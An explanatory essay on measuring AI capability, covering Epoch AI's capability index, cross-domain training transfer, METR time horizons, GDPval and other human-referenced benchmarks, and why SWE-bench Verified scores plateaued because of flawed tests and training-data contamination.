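These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at coding or at mathematics. Suppose that from one generation of models to the next, scores rise a lot in mathematics but only a little in coding. The general ECI gives each model a single capability value, so it can account for the difference only by giving the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes. The mathematics index then uses those slopes, and a steeper slope means scores must rise more to gain a point. As a result, the mathematics and coding indices rise by about the same amount. They can still show how one model compares with others at the time, or a sudden jump by one company in one domain.

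Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that in most generations, Claude models had a software engineering index above their general ECI and a mathematics index below it. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee later described the opposite profile in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led on mathematics but not on software engineering. The domain indices are noisier than the general ECI because Epoch AI calculates them from as few as two benchmarks. Still, they show the same weakness in Claude's mathematics as the component analysis, which used a different method.

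The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce an index for that domain.

### The deep view and the contingent view

In the same article on Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve each one.

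The history of language models is good evidence for the deep view. Developers trained networks to predict the next word of largely uncurated web text, and these networks overtook specialised systems at one language task after another without being trained separately for each. Greater size also seems to help in every domain. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) separated a general factor from benchmark-specific ones in the results of more than 4,000 open models. The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, while most of the specific factors hardly changed. It would be odd for a larger network to improve in so many domains at once if those domains had nothing in common.

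Supporters of the contingent view can point to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if progress in one area carried over to all the others. Claude's profile also fits this view, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models became very good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. An older example is AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

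Benchmark scores are almost equally consistent with one general ability and with several separate ones. Suppose a company has one team for coding and another for mathematics, and each team adds ten points to its own benchmark with every release. The two benchmarks would then be perfectly correlated, even though neither team's work helped the other. A single ability that added ten points to both would produce the same scores. Psychologists have the same difficulty with g, the general factor inferred from correlations among people's test scores. Krakauer distinguishes this well-established statistical regularity from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations could arise without such a capacity if different tests drew on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

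Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual that developers have not worked on, and checking whether its scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. People also notice benchmarks more when the best models do badly on them, which biases the choice of benchmark. Researchers can avoid these problems with an experiment in which they train a model in one domain and test it in others.

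### What training in one domain does for others

Most such experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both methods on the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same mathematics problems and nothing else. The worked solutions came from a larger model.

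| Test (% correct) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two methods produced similar gains in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also made the model much better at programming and science, but imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. How far an improvement spreads to other skills therefore depends on how the developer achieved it, which readers can't tell from a score.

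However, the gains in other domains may not be new ability. Training started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in answering questions. Almost any practice at reasoning step by step could help such a model use what it already knows. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a smaller base model in any one of four domains, including puzzles, raised its score on a mathematics test by about 20 points. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports a 21.8% improvement in algebra after training on games. The models still played the games badly after training, so it seems unlikely that they learned the algebra from them.

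*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers the same explanation. Models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text they first learn from, when they were trained in other domains. Logic, simulation and questions about tables are rarer in that text, and models improved at them mainly when trained on them directly. Even in mathematics and code, scores rose much less on the harder tests than on the easy ones.

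In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that had already learned to reason at length. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-based subjects. Mathematics training also improved coding, but mathematics and code training both lowered scores in subjects such as law, finance and medicine. No copy improved significantly on average outside its own domain. Results could differ for large models, but when Hu and colleagues compared existing models of different sizes, the larger ones had gained even more in their own domains relative to other domains.

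*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often lowered coding scores, whereas Huan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found that it raised them. The experiments used different models and training data, and the effect of mathematics training on coding evidently depends on such differences.

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with extensive extra training for programming at Google. It scored 1.05 times as high as the original on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but 0.96 times as high on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that combine text and images. Google regards the original's wider abilities as intact, which is fair for a drop of 4%. Still, anyone who had seen only the coding score would have expected the MMMU-Pro score to rise too.

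### What can pass from office work to coding

The most surprising result goes in the other direction, from office work to software. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but not software. The model's score still rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs than SWE-bench Verified. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that the same model also improved from 44.9% to 47.7% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

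The records of its work suggest how this happened. The trained model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, compared with 38% before, and it reread less. Its patches added 112 lines on average, down from 416. In one task, the original model changed a program's functions without looking for other code that still used the old ones, while the trained model found that code and updated it. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the training improved how the model organised long tasks, and that this helps with both office work and programming.

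This is good evidence that something useful can transfer between domains, but the experiment has several weaknesses. It was a single training run, with no comparison model given the same amount of other training. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have learned that model's general approach to tasks. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that its data are widely useful.

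The benefits of training on code can be narrower than this. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that practice at writing short, self-contained programs did little for a model's ability to fix bugs in large projects. Practice at writing documentation for such projects, which involves navigating them, helped more. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 realistic programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six coding benchmarks they tried, including two run in scaffolds not used in its training. The model improved mostly at the last stage of the work, such as checking every requirement and not breaking existing features. Similar habits might help outside coding, but Mehta and colleagues tested only coding.

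These experiments suggest that the scores reflect several abilities that partly overlap. Training on mathematics lowered scores in law and medicine, so a single ability can't explain every score, but training on office work improved programming, so the abilities aren't entirely separate. Habits such as planning and checking seem to transfer more readily than knowledge of a subject. A coding gain that comes from a larger network or better working habits is therefore more likely to appear in other fields than one that comes from practice on more repositories.

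### How many dimensions the scores have

The number of separate abilities behind a set of scores need not be a whole number. Sha and Zhao use a measure called effective dimensionality. If the principal components have shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the variance, then

effective dimensionality = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

Two components with equal shares give a value of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard gave 1.7. Two of these benchmarks, BBH (reasoning puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions), ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

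A single score leaves out information that has a large effect on the top of the ranking, even though 1.7 is much closer to one than to six and so seems to support using a single score. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. In 38% of them, the model that leads with equal weights did not come first, and 23 different models came first at least once. Some of these weightings were extreme, and with weights close to equal the winner changed in only 12% of cases. The equal-weight leader was a good all-rounder, but it came 441st on MATH. The leaders' overall scores were so close that small differences in the weights decided the order.

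Sha and Zhao also measured how the dimensionality changed with capability, in groups of 500 models. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle of the leaderboard and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the developers of the strongest models had different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions. If this also holds for today's leading models, a single number describes them less well than models in general. But the leaderboard covered only open models and had no coding benchmark.

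Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained four models, too few to establish a trend. Leading models also scored close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks by then, and correlations tend to fall when scores vary little.

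Other analyses find a few dimensions rather than one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that two dimensions capture most of the structure in a public 84-by-133 table of scores. A four-axis version of the ECI, also from 2026, gives each model four abilities and each benchmark four weights, then applies the usual S-curve to the weighted sum of the abilities. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. SWE-Bench Pro is one of the benchmarks that define the agentic axis.

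The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did. Some of that advantage probably came from including human test takers, who find many of the abstract puzzles easy. Only 6% of the table was filled, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the fit included extra assumptions, for example that a new release usually improves on the previous one in its family. The scores are better explained by more than one ability, but they are not yet enough to determine which abilities those are.

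### When a single score is valid

A measurement has construct validity if it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. For an average over several benchmarks, this depends partly on how well they agree. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average of them with positive weights can have a correlation with both of more than

√((1 + ρ)/2).

For SWE-bench and GPQA, which have a correlation of 0.72, the limit is 0.93, so an average of the two can represent both well. For MATH and MuSR in the 188-model subset, it is 0.42, so an average would be a poor measure of either kind of reasoning.

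The statistical method also affects whether the same scores appear to reflect one ability or several. In Kearns's data, an ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, so he built an alternative analysis that included size and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. When he kept the S-curve but left out model size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The S-curve, more than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

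Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard, from a single ability to a separate one for each benchmark. They preferred a combination in which each question depends on a general ability g and on a specific ability s that matters only for its own benchmark. In simplified form, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(a·g + c·s − b),

where b is the question's difficulty and a and c are the weights of the two abilities. With both weights at 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with g = 1 and s = 0 has a 73% chance of success, and so does a model with g = 0 and s = 1. If the benchmark were a coding test, the two would look equally capable, although one would be a strong model in general and the other a coding specialist.

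This matters most at the top of a ranking, where models that are unusually good at the chosen benchmarks tend to be. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by g alone, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

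## Comparing domains separately, against people

A general scale such as the ECI ranks models against one another, but it can't show how a model compares with a person or in which domains it falls short. Several other measures score domains or abilities separately, using human performance as the reference.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI's ability as a length of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR for software and research tasks, where it follows the ECI fairly closely. The calculation has four steps:

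1. Skilled people do each task against the clock, typically about four of them per task, with much the same instructions and tools as the AI. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length, so attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task.
2. An agent attempts every task several times (six in METR's current procedure), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
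3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results. If t is the length of a task, the curve is P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), and the fit finds the values of h and β that best match the results.
4. The curve passes through 50% where t equals h, so h is the time horizon.

The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original tasks it averaged about 0.6, which means that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a time horizon of two hours has these chances:

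| Time the task takes a person | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same agent reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, but that figure depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of the task. With a two-hour horizon, that curve puts the 80% point at 39 minutes and the chance of completing an eight-hour task at 6% rather than 23%. Both curves pass through 50% at two hours, so the same time horizon can go with quite different success rates on easier and harder tasks.

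An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are also new to the project, so someone who knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

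A reader who has never heard of the benchmark can understand a score in hours more easily than an ECI of 160. But converting scores into hours works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is not always true. Models fail at some spatial reasoning tasks that take people seconds, and they can do in a moment some things that would take a person a very long time.

Even within software, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.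 Human time is a more meaningful unit than an ECI point, but equal steps in it don't represent equal progress either.

### Time horizons outside software

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
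| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | measured differently | about 20 months |

Agents that could complete software tasks of about 100 minutes could thus handle only about two minutes' work when they had to click through a desktop. Poor tools may be part of the reason. The OSWorld paper, which tests agents on a desktop they see as images, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking doesn't obviously explain the similar results on WebArena, where agents receive the structure of a web page and don't have to find buttons in a picture.

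METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind software. This fits the other figures, because a fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, which take a little under two years at four months each. If the doubling times have held, the levels in the table will be far out of date by now, because 20 months at that pace would raise each one about thirtyfold.

In 2025, applying the software horizon to office work on a screen would have been wrong by a factor of about 50, although the software trend would have roughly predicted how fast computer use was improving. The driving figures suggest that even the pace of improvement may not carry over to every domain, though METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

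These estimates are rough. METR had results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard ones, for only some benchmarks. For the others, including OSWorld, it had a single percentage per agent, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. This assumption can cause large errors when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the benchmark.

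Some domains have no meaningful time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline puts the length at which it would answer half the questions correctly beyond 1,000 minutes, because a video's length has little effect on how hard the questions are. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. People build benchmarks where tasks are cheap to run and score, and developers can train models more easily on such tasks, so the domains with data are probably those where AI does best.

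### The latest horizons and the limits of METR's tasks

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally. The model succeeded on so many of the tasks that few were left for finding the limit of its ability, and the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

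METR has always had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original set, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, and Nguyen and Fithian now count 228 tasks, but experts supplied the human time for 29% of them. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Still, the evaluators saw it misread detailed instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

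The pace of improvement is better established than the horizon of any one model. The larger task set produced the same long-run doubling time as the old one, 196 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the time horizons take to double stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

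In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests in November to much longer tasks and to open-ended ones that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where judgement mattered. METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding and judgement are different abilities even within AI research, so a time horizon based on tasks that a program can check covers only part of that work.

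The difference may be large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data using the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which goes well beyond the lengths that METR's tasks can measure. But METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than paid work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

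### ADeLe: the demands of a task and the profile of a model

A time horizon measures how long a task a model can manage, but not why the model fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for investigating why by examining what each question requires. It uses written rubrics to rate every question on 18 scales of ability and knowledge. A rating of 0 means the question makes almost no demand of that kind, and 5+ means the demand is above the highest level the rubric describes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version contains 289,944 ratings, covering 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

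A model's profile comes from its results on these questions. Its ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which its success rate falls to half, so each of the 18 values resembles a time horizon measured in a different unit. An evaluator predicts how the model will do on a new question by rating the question on the same scales and comparing those ratings with the profile.

An invented example uses three of these scales, two models and two tasks. One task is to decide from a written description whether a sofa will fit around the corner of a staircase. The other is to calculate the load on a beam.

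| | Quantitative reasoning | Technical knowledge | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of model A | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Ability of model B | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Demands of the sofa task | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Demands of the beam task | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose a model needs all three abilities to succeed, and its chance of meeting each demand is σ(2 × (ability − demand)). For model A and the sofa, the three chances are σ(4), σ(5) and σ(−2), or 98%, 99% and 12%. Multiplying them gives a 12% chance of success, which is low because of spatial reasoning. Model B's chance on the same task is 63%. On the beam, model A has the better chance, at 36% compared with 6% for model B.

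The three abilities average 3.17 for both models, so a prediction based on the average alone would show no difference between them on either task. ADeLe's actual predictor learns from past results how the demands combine, rather than assuming that the chances multiply. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that this predictor works well on individual questions, including those from tasks and benchmarks it wasn't trained on.

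An ADeLe rating is based on the content of the question, so unlike a benchmark's difficulty in the ECI, it doesn't change when better models are released. But it depends on the rubrics, and a profile can't reveal a weakness in anything they leave out, such as handling the layout of a page. The first version has only text questions, so it can't detect weaknesses in vision, and a profile built from single questions may not apply to an agent that has to work on a project for hours.

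### GDPval and professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the finished work of models and professionals. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts compare a model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

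The headline score depends on how ties are counted. If graders prefer the model's work in 30 of 100 comparisons, prefer the professional's in 50 and see no difference in 20, the model "wins or ties" in 50% of cases, even though the professional wins more often. Readers therefore need to know whether a 50% score includes ties before taking it to mean that the model equals professionals.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 were approaching the quality of the experts' work and that scores had risen roughly in a straight line over time. This is consistent with the exponential growth METR found in time horizons. If time horizons double at a steady rate, the success rate on a fixed set of tasks follows an S-curve, whose middle part is nearly straight.

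GDPval covers 44 occupations, so it can show that a model does well at one job and badly at another. It also includes work that a program can't check, and its scores are easy to understand because they compare a model's work with that of someone who does the job. But it covers only the parts of a job that produce something to compare, such as a nurse's written care plan but not the care itself. Scores also rose when models had more time to reason, more context or a better scaffold, so a gain on GDPval may come from the system rather than the model.

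Results can differ under an employer's own standard. Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and Hong reports that none met the standard it sets for employees. When people graded the results against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the ECI. These percentages can't be compared directly with GDPval's because the tasks, graders and standards all differ. Evaluations that closely resemble real jobs tend to have this problem, since each is informative about its own kind of work but hard to combine with the others.

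### Easy questions and reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, is designed to find the easiest work that models get wrong, whereas the measures so far mostly test the hardest work they can do. Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts in which people showed leading models failing at elementary tasks, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

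Kelly and colleagues accepted a question only if it needed no expertise, was easy to explain and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each accepted question has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, which makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

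The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, on repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors spread at random, has only an 89% chance of giving four correct answers in a row. But errors also add up for users. Someone who has a model read a thousand forms a day, with nobody checking, will get about 30 errors a day at 97% accuracy.

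The difference between ability and reliability is clearer in weaker models. Kelly and colleagues compared twelve models, and each could solve at least 98.5% of the families when given several attempts. But their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. A benchmark that gives credit for one success in several attempts would give these twelve models almost identical scores.

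Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text, which suggests that the models often fail to identify what is in the picture, rather than only reasoning badly about it. The 73% is a share of all errors, so it also depends on how many questions have pictures. It doesn't mean that models misread most pictures, and the top models can't have, because they answered at least 96% of all questions correctly.

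All the questions come from a search for failures, so the exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It also can't distinguish models by their ability at difficult work. But it isolates the model better than an agent benchmark does, because each question needs a single answer and involves no tools or scaffold.

A benchmark that chose its questions without looking for failures would be better evidence of a general weakness in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) comes closer. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of visual task, from reading text in a picture to following a moving object, and it was designed to establish that people find the questions easy, independently of how models perform. Models still had consistent weaknesses. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified consist of text, so a model could improve on them for years without getting any better at vision.

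## Why a coding benchmark can stall while models keep improving

In February 2026, progress in AI coding seemed to have almost stopped, judged by SWE-bench Verified alone. After early leaps, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Two leading models of that month, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% and 80.6%.

Other measures rose much faster. In Epoch AI's data, the highest ECI rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, close to the seven points per half-year implied by the trend since 2024. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the harder SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That period doesn't exactly match the six months of ECI data, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 53.4% by February. Models were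 therefore improving in general, and apparently at coding too, while the score on one coding test hardly changed.

Part of the slowdown arose because developers publish scores from their own scaffolds. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, ran all the models in the same minimal scaffold and recorded 69.0% for GPT-5 and 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. This rise of nine points is larger than the six points in the developers' scores, but still much smaller than the rise on SWE-bench Pro.

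### The flat top of the curve

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation follows from the S-curve that the ECI uses to relate capability to scores. At the recent pace, models gain 14 ECI points in about a year. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, that gain raises a model's score from 24% to 86% if it starts at ECI 140, but only from 95.5% to 99.8% if it starts at 160.

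For small changes there is a simple rule. If a model's expected score is p, written as a fraction, and the benchmark's slope is α, then

percentage points gained per ECI point ≈ 100 × α × p × (1 − p).

With a slope of 0.21, one more ECI point raises a score by 5.3 percentage points at 50%, 1.9 at 90% and only 0.6 at 97%. Luck therefore distorts estimates of a model's ability more at high scores. A percentage point gained by luck makes a model look 0.2 ECI points better at 50% and 1.6 points better at 97%.

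The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. It estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% to an ECI of 176 ± 4. These margins assume that scores scatter equally at every level, which the essay warns is a poor assumption near the ends of the curve. Epoch AI's own fit lets the scatter shrink near 0% and 100%. With that assumption, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7 points, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

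A benchmark's designer can partly control where the curve flattens. A test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is very precise for models near that difficulty and nearly useless for others. Spreading the questions from easy to hard covers a wider range of models but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, so progress on the longer, harder ones has little effect on the total. In Vals AI's results, success on the 42 tasks that should take a person one to four hours more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, from 26% to 55%. That gain amounts to about 12 tasks, or 2.4 points of the overall score.

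Still, the flat top of the curve can't explain the plateau by itself, because a score of 80% is well below it. If SWE-bench Verified had the same slope as ARC-AGI, a gain of 6.2 ECI points would have raised the score from 74.9% to about 92%. With WeirdML's much shallower slope of 0.08, the score would still have reached 83%. Either SWE-bench Verified had an unusually shallow curve, or the top of its curve was below 100%.

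### Tasks that reject correct solutions

If some of a benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, the highest achievable score is below 100%. To see how common this was, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

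In about 49 of those tasks, the tests were too strict because they required details of the human fix that weren't in the issue. One issue concerned pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. It ignored type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The human who fixed it wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. A correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

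In about 26 others, the tests check for things the task description doesn't mention. One SymPy task, for example, is based on a pull request that fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven or so flawed tasks had other problems.

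Three developers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. They may have missed such flaws because a strict test looks reasonable when the reviewer can see the human fix. Epoch AI had also estimated a lower share of faulty tasks, 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty are 16% of the full set. But OpenAI audited only the tasks o3 had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution.

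If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

Out of a possible 83.6%, a score of 74.9% is already 90% of the maximum, and 80.9% is 97%. If the S-curve levels off at 83.6%, the rise between those two scores fits a gain of 6.2 ECI points with a slope of 0.20, almost the same as ARC-AGI's. A lower ceiling and an ordinary curve would therefore be enough to produce the plateau, without any slowdown in the models. The similarity to ARC-AGI's slope could be a coincidence, since a very shallow curve with no lower ceiling fits the same two scores.

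The flawed tasks also did not set a firm limit on scores. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model could still pass some of them. It might name its function get_annotation to match the surrounding code's style, or notice and fix all three problems in the SymPy function. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, averaged over five runs, according to the system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) that Anthropic published in April 2026.

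That result surprised people who had taken the ceiling for granted. One commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, but had never published it because the benchmark seemed to saturate at some unknown point well below 100%. Applied to the new score, the method gave a time horizon of 34.4 hours, up from 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Such conversions are very sensitive to the assumed maximum score, so it would be unwise to rely on the 34.4-hour estimate.

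### Answers in the training data

Models can also pass a broken test by already knowing the answer. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that Django had perhaps added such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2, which could only have come from later material about Django. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record rose during the plateau.

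OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the description, human fix and tests for each task, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much contamination each answer showed, and in the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, wrote out details of the issue and its exact fix.

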